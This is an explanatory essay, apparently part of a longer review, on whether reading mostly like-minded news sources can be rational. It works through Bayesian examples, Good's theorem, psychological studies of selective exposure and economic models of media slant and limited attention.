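# Can it be rational to listen mostly to people who agree with you? Selective exposure under limited attention and doubt about sources

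## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Selective exposure means choosing sources or items that agree with what one already believes more often than those that disagree. Readers do it with newspapers and the accounts they follow, and investors do it even with their own money at stake, as the economists Martinez and Tenev (2020) point out in *Optimal Echo Chambers*. The usual explanation is that people are biased because they like hearing that they are right. Several theorists, including Martinez and Tenev, argue that someone who wants only the truth might do the same.

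A voter has twenty minutes a day for news. Her region raised its minimum wage two years ago and will soon vote on whether to repeal the increase. One outlet reports that the increase led to job losses, and another reports that it did not. She has no payroll data and no way to check either outlet's reporting, but from what she has seen around her, she already thinks jobs were probably lost. Most days she reads the outlet that agrees with her. Is she being unreasonable?

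### Choosing, interpreting and being fed

The question is hard to answer partly because writers use the term "echo chamber" in different senses. Martinez and Tenev use it broadly, for an environment in which a person mostly meets views similar to their own. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a review of the social science, adopts a definition that also requires the space to be enclosed, so that nothing from outside rebuts what people hear within it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reserves the term for groups whose members also learn to distrust outsiders. Below, the term has the broad sense unless otherwise noted.

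The choice of definition affects how many people count as living in an echo chamber. Somebody who reads a partisan paper and also watches the BBC may live in one on the broad definition but not on the enclosed definition, which fits few people. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies and found that differences in method explain much of the disagreement among them. Studies of who connects with whom on social media often find echo chambers, while studies, including surveys, of everything a person reads and watches tend not to.

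Belief polarisation is a widening gap between groups in what they think is true. It differs from growing dislike between them, and the two need not move together. The Reuters Institute reports that disagreement about political issues has declined in many countries over the long run, while hostility towards the other side has risen in some.

A person can end up with one-sided information through choosing sources, through interpreting their reports (deciding how far to believe them), or through a ranking algorithm that shows her material she never asked for. The third is what people usually mean by a "filter bubble". In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), participants' party identification had only a small and inconsistent relationship with how much partisan news the search engine showed them, and a more consistent one with the results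 they chose to follow. Algorithms can still affect opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and found that moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their opinions in a conservative direction. The question about rationality concerns how people choose sources and interpret reports, since it makes little sense to ask whether these users were rational in choosing a feed that was assigned to them.

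### Priors, posteriors and a report of known quality

In the models where listening mostly to like-minded sources can be rational, the voter is a Bayesian agent, which means she holds beliefs as probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule and chooses whatever is best given those probabilities. Her prior is the probability she assigns before seeing a piece of evidence, and her posterior is the probability she assigns afterwards. Her evidence consists of signals, which are reports from a source that carry some information about the true state of the world. Source quality is how closely a source's reports track the truth.

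Bayes' rule gives the posterior for a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how likely the evidence was overall. Suppose the voter's prior that the wage rise cost jobs is 70 per cent and, for now, that she knows a certain outlet gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not jobs were lost. The outlet will report job losses either because they happened and it got the story right (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) or because they did not happen and it got the story wrong (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). The overall probability of such a report is therefore 0.62, and if she reads one, her posterior is 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or about 90 per cent. If the outlet reports no losses, the same calculation gives 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 37 per cent.

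The unwelcome report moves her belief by 33 points, compared with 20 for the welcome one. But if she averages the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each report is, she gets exactly the 70 per cent she started with. A Bayesian cannot expect a source, on average, to make her more convinced, so reading the evidence honestly is a poor way to seek reassurance.

### When a report is worth having

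Evidence can change a belief without being of any use. Suppose the voter wants to vote on the right side: for repeal if the rise led to job losses, and for keeping the rise if it didn't. Without reading further, she votes for repeal and has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If she reads the outlet that is right 80 per cent of the time, she follows its report, because a report of no losses would lower her belief that the rise led to job losses to below 50 per cent. Her chance of being right then goes up to 80 per cent, so the report is worth ten percentage points to her.

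If the outlet were right only 60 per cent of the time, a report of no losses would lower her probability from 70 to about 61 per cent, and she would still vote for repeal. Her vote would be the same whatever the outlet printed, and her chance of being right would stay at 70 per cent, so the report would be worth nothing to her even though it changed her opinion. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms gives the general rule that an informed decision is better in expectation than an uninformed one only if there is some probability that the information will affect the decision.

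### Good's theorem, and the puzzle it creates

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof that a free report can never be worth less than nothing to a Bayesian agent. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the idea to Frank Ramsey's unpublished papers, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's work of 1954.

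The theorem is about expected utility, which is the sum of the benefits of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A Bayesian agent who makes a free observation before choosing always has at least as much expected utility as one who chooses straight away. The voter's case shows every step of the proof. Each cell below gives the joint probability that the 80 per cent outlet makes the report named in that column and that the vote named in that row is the right one.

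| | Reports job losses | Reports no losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for repeal | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Vote to keep the rise | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Best vote after each report | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Without reading, she must pick one row and take its total, so the best she can get is 0.70. If she reads first, she can pick the better cell in each column and add them up. Writing f(j, k) for the cell with act j and report k, the theorem is the inequality

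Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The sum of the best cells is never less than the total for the best single row, because she can always choose the same row whatever the report. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that may set a different tax regime in each state can do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that must apply a single regime to the whole country.

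Skyrms points out that the proof requires that the observation not alter the thing observed, as striking a match to see whether it is dry would, and that the person be certain of updating by Bayes' rule and then choosing well. Ahmed and Salow add stranger cases. In one, a person glances at an unmarked clock whose hand has sixty possible positions, and the glance fixes the position only to within one either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves open 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so someone betting on odd or even comes away leaning towards the wrong answer. The same happens wherever the hand is, and she cannot correct for it because she cannot tell exactly which three positions the glance has left open, so she does better not to look. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion clearly false. The clock case matters little to the dispute over news,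 but the condition about updating does matter, because the theorem does not apply to a reader who expects clever rhetoric to sway her against her better judgement.

For everyone else, this result makes selective exposure look bad. If free evidence never lowers expected utility, the voter gains nothing by shutting out the other outlet and may well lose. This holds even if she distrusts the outlet. In Ahmed and Salow's example of a free racing tip, the bettor need not think the tipster is reliable. As long as the bettor has some opinion about how reliable the tipster is, listening is never worse in expectation than not listening. At most, distrust can reduce the value of a report to zero, by making it too weak to change what the voter does.

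The voter's choice may still be rational, because Good's theorem covers only free evidence. Ahmed and Salow say explicitly that evidence is not free if getting it takes money or time, or means giving up another opportunity. The voter has twenty minutes, and if she spends them on one outlet she does not hear the other. Suppose one outlet is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent, while her unaided judgement is right 70 per cent of the time. The theorem favours hearing either outlet over hearing neither, but it does not rank the two. She should read both if she has time. If she has time for only one, choosing the like-minded source (one whose reports lean toward the view she already holds) is no longer an obvious mistake. Martinez and Tenev model this limit by letting their agent observe a single signal before acting.

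How scarce attention is is debatable. According to the Reuters Institute, web-tracking estimates suggest that people in Britain spend roughly three to six per cent of their online time on news. That is a small share, but it does not prove that they could not give news more attention.

### Three things "rational" can mean

The voter's choice may be rational in the sense that it serves her aims, which is what "rational" means in the Bayesian models. Whether it is rational in this sense depends on what her aims are. Martinez and Tenev give their agent only one aim, to bring her action as close as possible to the true state of the world. Someone who also wants comfort, or good standing with her friends, might serve her aims well by choosing news that leaves her badly misinformed.

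Whether the voter's resulting belief is justified is a separate question. In *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, the philosopher Worsnip describes an "austere" view on which standards of evidence apply only to beliefs, and choosing a newspaper is a practical decision. On that view, the voter can read only one side and still believe responsibly, provided she allows for the slant. Worsnip tests the view with a story adapted from Roger White. At a party for economics professors, someone asks each professor at the door whether interest rates will rise and has those who disagree shot. A guest then finds that every professor inside expects a rise. The guest must discount this agreement if she knows how it came about, but is blameless for treating it as good evidence if she has no way of knowing. If she had instead turned away the dissenters herself without noticing, Worsnip thinks she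 would be open to criticism for how she gathered her evidence, even if she responded faultlessly to what she gathered. This is one of Worsnip's reasons for rejecting the austere view.

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks model scientists who learn from their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. They prove that, on some ways of judging success, a method that is good for a scientist working alone can be bad for a community that adopts it, and vice versa. For example, a researcher who clings to a favourite theory against strong evidence may be unreasonable but still help a field that would otherwise drop the theory too soon. So proving that each voter chooses her news sensibly would not prove that the electorate is well informed.

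### The rival answers

Those who see selective exposure as a bias hold that people choose agreeable reports to protect their beliefs, at the expense of accuracy. Theorists of limited attention reply that, even when everyone knows how good each source is, a like-minded source can be the most useful one to someone who can take in only a few reports, because its rare disagreements are worth acting on. Martinez and Tenev argue that when people can't tell accurate sources from inaccurate ones, a report close to what someone already believes is more likely to have come from an accurate source. Among philosophers, Worsnip holds that people have an obligation to read across political lines, whereas *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology* argues that the fault lies in relying on an unreliable source, not in hearing only one side as such. It is also possible that each person chooses reasonably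 and people still end up believing false things or drifting further apart.

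## The case that selective exposure is a bias

The usual view is that the voter reads the outlet that agrees with her because the other one makes her uncomfortable. The American psychologist Leon Festinger gave this idea its classic form in 1957, in his theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash, such as "I am going to vote for repeal" and "the wage rise did no harm". Festinger held that people committed to a view relieve or prevent this discomfort by gathering information that supports the view and neglecting information that doesn't.

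An early test supported the theory. In 1961 the psychologist Adams asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then let them choose a speech to hear. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that supported their view.

### Doubts about whether the preference exists

David Sears and Jonathan Freedman reviewed 14 research reports in 1965 and found that people who could choose freely were as likely to contradict Festinger's prediction as to confirm it. They accepted that audiences are lopsided, but argued that people mostly come across agreeable material because there is more of it around them. They called this "de facto" selective exposure. For example, a voter in a conservative town with one conservative newspaper will read conservative news whether or not she prefers it.

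Sears and Freedman (1967), in *Selective Exposure to Information*, re-examined whether people have a psychological tendency to prefer information that supports their views. They challenged a study of the 1940 American presidential election in which Republicans read mainly pro-Republican material while Democrats read both sides equally. As Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) recount in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, the Republican Party had spent more than twice as much as the Democrats on the campaign. After Sears and Freedman adjusted for how much material each party had put out, the Democrats appeared more selective than the Republicans. What people read therefore doesn't reliably show what they would choose if material from both sides were equally available.

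### What the pooled experiments found

Laboratory studies can offer people equal amounts of supporting and opposing material. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies from 67 reports, covering 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 participants. Typically, participants stated an opinion or made a decision, then chose what to read from a list of titles or abstracts, half supporting their position and half opposing it.

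The average preference for agreeing items was d = 0.36, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people had to choose between one agreeing and one opposing article, this corresponds to about 66 per cent choosing the agreeing one. For political topics d was 0.46, which corresponds to about 70 per cent. So the preference exists, but Sears and Freedman had good reason to find the record confusing. In one of their own experiments, about a criminal trial, participants who favoured conviction strongly preferred new arguments for the other side (d = −1.00).

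Hart and colleagues explain the variation with two motives, the desire to protect one's existing views (defence motivation) and the desire to form correct ones (accuracy motivation). They sorted the groups by conditions that should strengthen one motive or the other.

| Comparison | d in the first case | d in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Issue touches lasting values / does not | 0.51 | 0.24 |
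| Closed-minded / open-minded participants | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Strong / weak commitment to the view (studies that varied it) | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| High / low confidence in the view | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing items come from experts / novices | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Agreeing items more useful / opposing items more useful | 0.54 | −0.39 |

The first three rows are what Festinger would have expected. The fourth also counts against the view that people pick agreeable sources because they trust their own opinions, since the least confident participants were the most selective. But these studies treated very different things as "confidence", including anxiety, mood and false feedback about participants' judgement. In two studies by Brechan, the more confident participants were more selective.

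In one experiment behind the row about experts, which involved a financial decision, the expert was an economics professor and the novice a 15-year-old student. Hart and colleagues argue that a novice's objections pose no threat, so people have no need to avoid them. But a truth-seeker wouldn't avoid them either, because she has no reason to prefer one worthless source to another. The figure of 0.41 is better evidence for bias, because it measures how far people favoured experts who agreed with them over experts who disagreed. Even so, the quality of the agreeing and opposing items nearly always rose and fell together across the studies (their rank correlation was 0.96), so few participants had to choose between a good source that disagreed with them and a poor one that agreed.

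In the last row the preference reverses, and Hart and colleagues attribute this to accuracy motivation. That interpretation is generous, because one way experimenters made opposing items more useful was to tell participants that they would have to debate the issue, and a debater reads the other side's arguments in order to rebut them. The result, which rests on 11 of the 300 groups, does show that people will give up agreeable reading when they have a practical use for opposing material. But the preference for agreeable material was about as strong when the topic had real consequences for participants as when it had none.

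Together, the defence conditions accounted for 13 per cent of the variation between groups, and the accuracy conditions for another 7 per cent. Hart and colleagues conclude that defence is the stronger motive. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and the evidence comes largely from students in laboratories, who usually chose among about four items.

### Judging evidence by its conclusion

The bias account gets stronger if people also misjudge what they read. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring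 states with and without it. The experimenters had the before-and-after study favour deterrence for some students and the neighbouring-states study favour it for others.

Students on each side rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. After reading both, they also reported holding their original views more strongly, although this relied on their own account of how they had changed. Ditto, Liu and Clark (2018) later compared liberals and conservatives across many experiments in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* and found partisan bias in both, which suggests that the habit is not confined to one political camp.

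A reader who avoids the other side's outlets often says that they are unreliable. If she judged them unreliable because of their conclusions, her doubt comes from her bias and cannot excuse it. If Martinez and Tenev are right, though, a surprising conclusion can be a fair reason to suspect a study.

### Paying to avoid the other side

Frimer and colleagues tested whether people would accept a smaller possible prize to avoid reading opposing views. In September 2015 they asked 202 Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal throughout the country. They then assigned everyone to read eight statements against their own position and answer a question about each, with entry into a draw for $10. Participants could switch to eight statements supporting their position, but then the prize would be $7. Of the 202 participants, 127 (63 per cent) switched, and the share was almost the same on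 each side of the issue. In a repeat with 245 people, 62 per cent switched.

It is hard to see why someone who wanted only the truth and the money would give up the larger prize to read her own side's statements. By Good's theorem, a free look at the other side's statements can't be worth less than nothing to her. Choosing her own side's would make sense only if she would learn enough more from them to make up for the smaller prize, and she has probably heard most of them before. In separate surveys of voters, Frimer and colleagues found that people knew more about their own side's reasons than about the other side's. If neither set could change any decision she has to make, both are worthless to her and she should take the $10.

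Time can't explain the switch, because both options involved the same number of statements and questions. Expecting the other side's arguments to be poor doesn't explain it on its own either, because a participant who expects to learn nothing from them has no reason to pay for different reading unless she expects that reading to be better. She might expect hostile statements to be more tiring to read, or fear that clever rhetoric would mislead her, in which case Good's theorem does not apply. Or she might find it unpleasant to read eight arguments against her own marriage, which is an understandable motive but has nothing to do with finding out the truth.

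The experiment is better evidence of which way people lean than of how strongly. The instructions did not state the odds of winning, so a participant who assumed one prize and about 200 entrants would have valued the extra $3 at a cent and a half. Random clicking would have produced 50 per cent, so the excess to be explained may be only 13 points. Frimer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral option. Without one, such as a $7 draw for reading about something else, we cannot tell whether participants gave up the chance of more money to hear their own side or to avoid the other.

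Their survey of Canadian voters before the 2015 election partly separates the two, because it included undecided voters. Compared with those voters, supporters of the left-wing New Democrats wanted to hear more from their own side and less from Conservatives. Conservatives also wanted to hear more from their own side, but were no less willing than undecided voters to hear from New Democrats. The preference for agreement was therefore more consistent than the aversion to disagreement.

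Another survey found the same preference on questions such as Coke or Pepsi and aisle or window seat. It is hard to see a liking for window seats as a treasured belief that needs defending, so these answers look more like a simple liking for agreement than like the avoidance of threat that Festinger described. In a final study, of 236 people, participants who expected to feel bad on hearing the other side were less interested in hearing it. But one of the four items that Frimer and colleagues used to measure dissonance was whether listening would take a lot of effort, which would also matter to a tired person seeking the truth.

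### Readers who enjoy agreement

Economists can express a liking for agreement as one term in a reader's utility, alongside the value of information. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, do this for newspapers that compete for readers. A newspaper receives some data d and publishes a report n, and the difference between them is its slant s. The paper slants by leaving facts out rather than by making them up. If the paper costs P, a reader who believes the true figure is b gets

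U = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of reading the news, χ is how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ is how much she dislikes reports that differ from her belief. A rational reader has φ = 0 and wants the data as they are. For readers who all share the belief b, the most profitable report is

n = (φb + χd) ÷ (φ + χ)

Suppose the voter and all her neighbours believe the wage rise cost 1,000 jobs, while the data point to 200. If they dislike slant and disagreement equally, their newspaper will report 600. A second newspaper would also report 600, and the two would compete only on price. Even a reader with no political leaning gets slanted news in this model, because she too would rather not change her mind.

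Competition makes the slant worse when readers disagree. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from 1,000 jobs lost to 1,000 jobs gained. Two competing papers will then slant their reports toward 1,500 lost and 1,500 gained, beyond even their most extreme readers, because papers that differ more sharply can charge higher prices. With the same data as before, one reports 850 jobs lost and the other 650 gained. A reader who took both could work out the truth, because each paper prints the facts that the other leaves out. Mullainathan and Shleifer call her the "conscientious reader". Most readers in their model don't take both, because the paper slanted against their beliefs would annoy them.

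According to *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a reader who wants only useful information may still choose an outlet that selects or summarises facts with a slant like her own. But she will never want it to misreport facts or suppress them needlessly, since that makes its reports less useful to her. Only a reader who enjoys agreement could want that, and if the pleasure is great enough, she will accept news that contains no information at all. Evidence that people knowingly prefer an outlet that hides inconvenient facts would therefore strongly support the bias account.

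A person also loses little by indulging such a taste in politics. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a model by Bernhardt, Krasa and Polborn in which partisans draw correct inferences from whatever they read, but choose what to read because they enjoy bad news about the other party. A single vote almost never decides an election, so each partisan loses practically nothing by being misinformed, but the electorate can still choose the wrong candidate.

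### When changing one's mind is itself costly

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model it is the report that causes the displeasure. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, attach the cost to the revision of belief. Their agent starts with a prior p, sees evidence o, and settles on the new belief q that gives the highest value of

(pleasure of holding q) + α × (how well q explains o) − λ × (distance from p to q)

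The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weight α is how much the agent cares about fitting the evidence, and λ is how reluctant she is to change her beliefs. When no belief is more pleasant than another and both weights equal one, the best q is the posterior from Bayes' rule.

If the pleasure of believing that jobs were lost is u times the probability she gives it, the formula works out as

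new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^(α/λ) × e^(u/λ)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if jobs were lost, divided by its probability if they were not. The voter began at 70 per cent, and a report of no losses from the outlet that is right 80 per cent of the time should move her to 37 per cent. If changing her mind bothers her twice as much (λ = 2) but she has no preferred belief, she moves only to 54 per cent and still votes for repeal. If λ is 1 but she wants it to be true that jobs were lost (u = 1), she moves to 61 per cent.

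Only one of the two departures from Bayes' rule, u, makes her favour a side. A high penalty for revision (λ) makes her respond less to all news, so that with λ = 2 a welcome report would take her to only 82 per cent instead of 90. Hyland and Albarracin found the same in a simulation where an agent had to choose between evidence for its preferred belief that called for a large revision and evidence against it that called for a small one. The agent chose the agreeable evidence when λ was low and the disagreeable evidence when λ was above a certain threshold.

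Hyland and Albarracin call this behaviour adaptive, because changing one's mind takes mental effort and can lose a person friends, status or a job. If those burdens are real, avoiding them can serve a person's aims, and in that sense it is rational. But this doesn't defend someone who wants only the truth. A voter with limited attention learns less, but she can still draw the right conclusion from what she learns. In this model, she sees the evidence and still doesn't believe what it supports. When the pleasure term drives the result, the model describes a bias and explains what purpose it serves. Without that term, the model describes limited mental resources and no longer explains why people prefer their own side.

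Even the claim that the bias serves people's interests is doubtful. Hyland and Albarracin cite experiments in which American partisans greatly overestimated how harshly their own side would punish them for dissenting (d of about 0.87). Someone who shuts out evidence to avoid a punishment that would never come misjudges her own interests. Social penalties also fall mainly on what people say in public, and a voter can read the other outlet at home without telling anyone. So far the model is based on simulations, with no data on real readers.

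### What the bias account predicts

If people choose agreeable news for comfort, they should keep doing so even when they know how good each source is and have plenty of time to read. Knowing a source's quality would not make an unwelcome report more pleasant, and they could spend the extra time reading more agreeable news. Their decisions should also be less accurate, and *A New Look at Selective-Exposure Effects*, a review of the psychological research, reports that they are. This is weaker support than it seems, because a truth-seeker who can read only a little will also make mistakes.

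The evidence on source quality so far leans towards the bias account. Besides the preference for experts who share one's views in the pooled studies, Hyland and Albarracin cite work by Westerwick and colleagues in which people choosing political material online spent more time with items that matched their views, whatever the quality of the source. A sceptic can reply that partisans may distrust a source despite its expert title. Peter Fischer and colleagues, and Miriam Metzger and colleagues, have designed experiments to separate such distrust from the wish for comfort.

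The pooled studies give the bias account less support on time pressure. Hart and colleagues include an experiment by Smith and colleagues that varied time pressure. Among participants with no particular task, the preference for agreeing items was 0.33 under time pressure and 0.15 without it. Among those who expected to have to express their opinion, it was 0.99 under time pressure and 0.26 without it. A steady taste for agreement does not explain why having more time reduced the preference so much.

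## The case from limited attention, when source quality is known

Limited attention might explain why people became less selective when they had more time. It can also make selective exposure sensible for someone who doesn't care about comfort. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, found that under reasonable conditions a rational decision maker using imperfect advice should practise selective exposure. This holds even if biased advice is no cheaper or more pleasant to hear than neutral advice.

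Suppose a president leans towards a military strike and has time to consult only one adviser. A dove will probably advise against the strike whatever the facts, so that objection tells the president very little. A hawk will probably approve, so if even the hawk objects, the president should reconsider. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy and held that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

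### Two experts and one question

*Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2019) gives a version of this argument simple enough to work out by hand. A person has to guess whether the truth is blue or red, and earns 1 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. She thinks blue is more likely, with prior probability π. Before guessing, she can question one of two experts for free.

The blue expert always says "blue" when the truth is blue. When the truth is red, the blue expert says "blue" with probability λB and "red" otherwise. The red expert has the opposite bias, always saying "red" when the truth is red and wrongly saying "red" with probability λR when it is blue. Both experts can be thought of as telling the truth when they know it and naming their favourite colour when they don't. The person knows both error rates.

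If she asks the blue expert and follows the answer, she goes wrong only when the truth is red and the expert says "blue" anyway:

chance of a right guess with the blue expert = 1 − (1 − π)λB

If she asks the red expert and follows the answer, she goes wrong only when the truth is blue and the expert says "red":

chance of a right guess with the red expert = 1 − πλR

She could also ignore the red expert and always guess blue, which is right with probability π. Following the red expert is better only if λR is below (1 − π) ÷ π.

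If her prior is 0.8 and both experts have error rates of 0.5, the blue expert will agree with her 90 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent of the time, the blue expert says "red", which happens only if the truth is red, so she switches and is certain to be right. Her overall chance of guessing right is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 per cent.

The red expert will disagree with her 60 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2). Because she expects red experts to say "red", hearing it only lowers her probability for blue to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds, and she still guesses blue. The rest of the time the red expert says "blue", which proves her right but doesn't change her guess either. Her chance of guessing correctly is therefore 80 per cent, the same as if she had asked nobody.

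The same formulas cover weaker priors and unequal experts:

| Prior for blue (π) | Red expert's error rate (λR) | Blue expert's error rate (λB) | Right guess, asking blue | Right guess, asking red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 72% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 86% | 80% |

In the second row she does follow the red expert, because 0.5 is below 0.4 ÷ 0.6, but she still does better with the blue one. In the third row the opposing expert is the better choice. Comparing the two chances of error, πλR and (1 − π)λB, gives the general condition. She should ask the red expert only if

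λR < ((1 − π) ÷ π) × λB

With a prior of 0.6 and λB = 0.7, this means that the red expert's error rate must be below 0.47, and 0.3 passes easily. With a prior of 0.8 it must be below 0.175, so 0.3 fails, even though the red expert errs less than half as often as the blue one. (Most participants in Montanari and Nunnari's experiment chose the red expert in this last case too.)

The voter who thinks job losses are 70 per cent likely is in the same position. Suppose that when an outlet's readers expect something false, the outlet still reports it as true half the time. Reading her own outlet raises her chance of voting the right way from 70 to 85 per cent, while reading the other one leaves it at 70. The other outlet would be the better choice only if its error rate fell below about 21 per cent.

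Even if she found the time to read both outlets, her chance of being right in this model would still be 85 per cent. If either outlet reports against its own lean, she knows the truth. If both report what they usually report, she has to go with the more likely possibility, which is the one her own outlet has already reported. A report from a second outlet on her own side, with independent mistakes, would raise her chance to 92.5 per cent.

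The argument doesn't justify every partisan choice of sources, though. An outlet that never reports against its own side has an error rate of 1, and the formula then gives 1 − (1 − π) = π, so reading it is worth nothing. A like-minded source is worth reading only if it sometimes prints unwelcome news and the reader then believes it. Some readers apparently do. Che and Mierendorff cite a study by Chiang and Knight, which found that newspapers' endorsements of presidential candidates swayed people only when the endorsements went against the paper's usual slant.

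Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, reach a similar conclusion using quantum probability. In their model, a neutral source minimises the chance of error for someone who thinks two hypotheses equally likely. As that person's prior for one hypothesis rises, the source that minimises error leans further towards it. The model assumes that the reports of different sources have no joint probability distribution, which is a strange assumption for sources such as newspapers. The two-expert model needs only ordinary probability to produce a preference for like-minded sources.

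### How a lean becomes a conviction

One well-chosen report does no harm. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, considers what happens when a person keeps choosing advisers in this way. The advisers give coarse information. For example, one might study a detailed estimate of how many jobs the wage rise eliminated, then say only "repeal" or "keep". An adviser who says "keep" on slight evidence is of little use to someone who strongly favours repeal, because slight evidence won't change her mind. She prefers one who says "keep" only when the evidence is strong, and such an adviser will usually say "repeal".

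In the voter's case, a report of job losses from her own outlet raises her confidence from 70 to 82 per cent, and a second one, with an independent chance of error, raises it to 90. A report of no losses would reduce it to zero. Before she reads the first report, the probability of a 12-point rise is 0.85 and that of a 70-point fall is 0.15, so her expected change is zero, as it must be for a Bayesian. Most readers of such an outlet therefore become a little more convinced, while a few change their minds completely.

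A voter who reads an outlet that agrees with her can stay wrong indefinitely if reading takes time. When she is 70 per cent confident, a report raises her chance of being right by 15 percentage points. The gain falls to about 9 points at 82 per cent confidence and just under 5 at 90. If the time a report takes is worth 5 points to her, she will stop after two agreeing reports. Suppose the wage rise destroyed no jobs. Her outlet still has a one-in-four chance of reporting losses twice running, which would leave her 90 per cent confident that jobs were lost and with no reason to check. This is what Suen means when he says that a short-run bias can become perpetual if information is costly.

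Suen also finds that opinion can polarise. Suppose the voter has a neighbour who puts only 30 per cent on job losses and reads the other outlet. If there were no losses, that outlet will say so, and two reports will take the neighbour down to 10 per cent. One time in four, the voter never hears the contrary news, and the pair end up about 81 points apart instead of 40. The other three times, the voter learns the truth and the gap shrinks to about 10 points. Over many such pairs, the average gap falls from 40 points to about 27.

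### When to read the other side first

In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, Che and Mierendorff (2019) let the reader decide after each report whether to keep reading, which changes the advice for people who are only moderately sure. Like the two experts, each source reports against its lean only when the truth is against it, so such a report settles the matter.

In one of Che and Mierendorff's examples, a right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and each report costs 0.125. The reader can take at most two reports. When the truth goes against a source's lean, the source has an 85 per cent chance of saying so. If only one report were possible, she should always choose the like-minded source, provided that she was unsure enough to read anything at all. With two available, her best choice depends on how sure she is:

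| Probability she gives to her favoured side | Best first step |
|---|---|
| 50 to 73 per cent | Read the opposing source |
| 73 to 93 per cent | Read the like-minded source |
| Above 93 per cent | Decide without reading |

A voter who is 70 per cent sure that jobs were lost should therefore start with the outlet she disagrees with. If jobs were lost, that outlet will probably report it, so she has about a 60 per cent chance of being able to stop after one report. If it reports no losses, her belief that jobs were lost drops to 26 per cent, and she reads the same outlet again because it now leans the same way as she does. This plan gives her a 98.4 per cent chance of being right and takes 1.4 reports on average. If she starts with her own outlet instead, her best plan is to stop after one report, with a 95.5 per cent chance of being right. After subtracting the attention spent on reading,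 the first plan is worth 0.793 and the second 0.785.

She goes to the other side for confirmation. An outlet that doubts the job losses will report them only on excellent evidence, so she can trust such a report. This gives her a chance to stop early. If she had to use two reports anyway, she would do better to get both from her own side, which would make her right 99.3 per cent of the time.

Che and Mierendorff's main model has no limit on the number of reports. When reading takes a great deal of effort, nobody reads. When it takes moderate effort, people with extreme beliefs decide at once and everyone else reads the like-minded source. People with moderate beliefs turn to the opposing source only when reading takes little effort. If they don't find the proof they are hoping for, they become steadily less sure, until they divide their time equally between the two sides and wait for proof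 from either. They take longer to decide but are never wrong. Readers of the like-minded source stop once they feel sure enough, and are sometimes wrong.

So having more time can make people less selective, as it did in Smith and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment didn't measure how sure participants were. The range of beliefs for which the opposing source is best also widens as mistakes become more serious. This applies more to jurors than to voters, since a single mistaken vote almost never changes an election's result. Elections also have a date, but the version of the model that Che and Mierendorff apply to them has no deadline. They conjecture that the pattern would hold if the deadline were far enough away.

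They conclude that readers of like-minded sources become more polarised over time. They measure polarisation as the distance between the median belief of people above 50 per cent and the median belief of people below it. A reader who switches sides because of the news is counted with her new side, so the measure can rise even while many people are discovering the truth.

### What attention costs, and for whom

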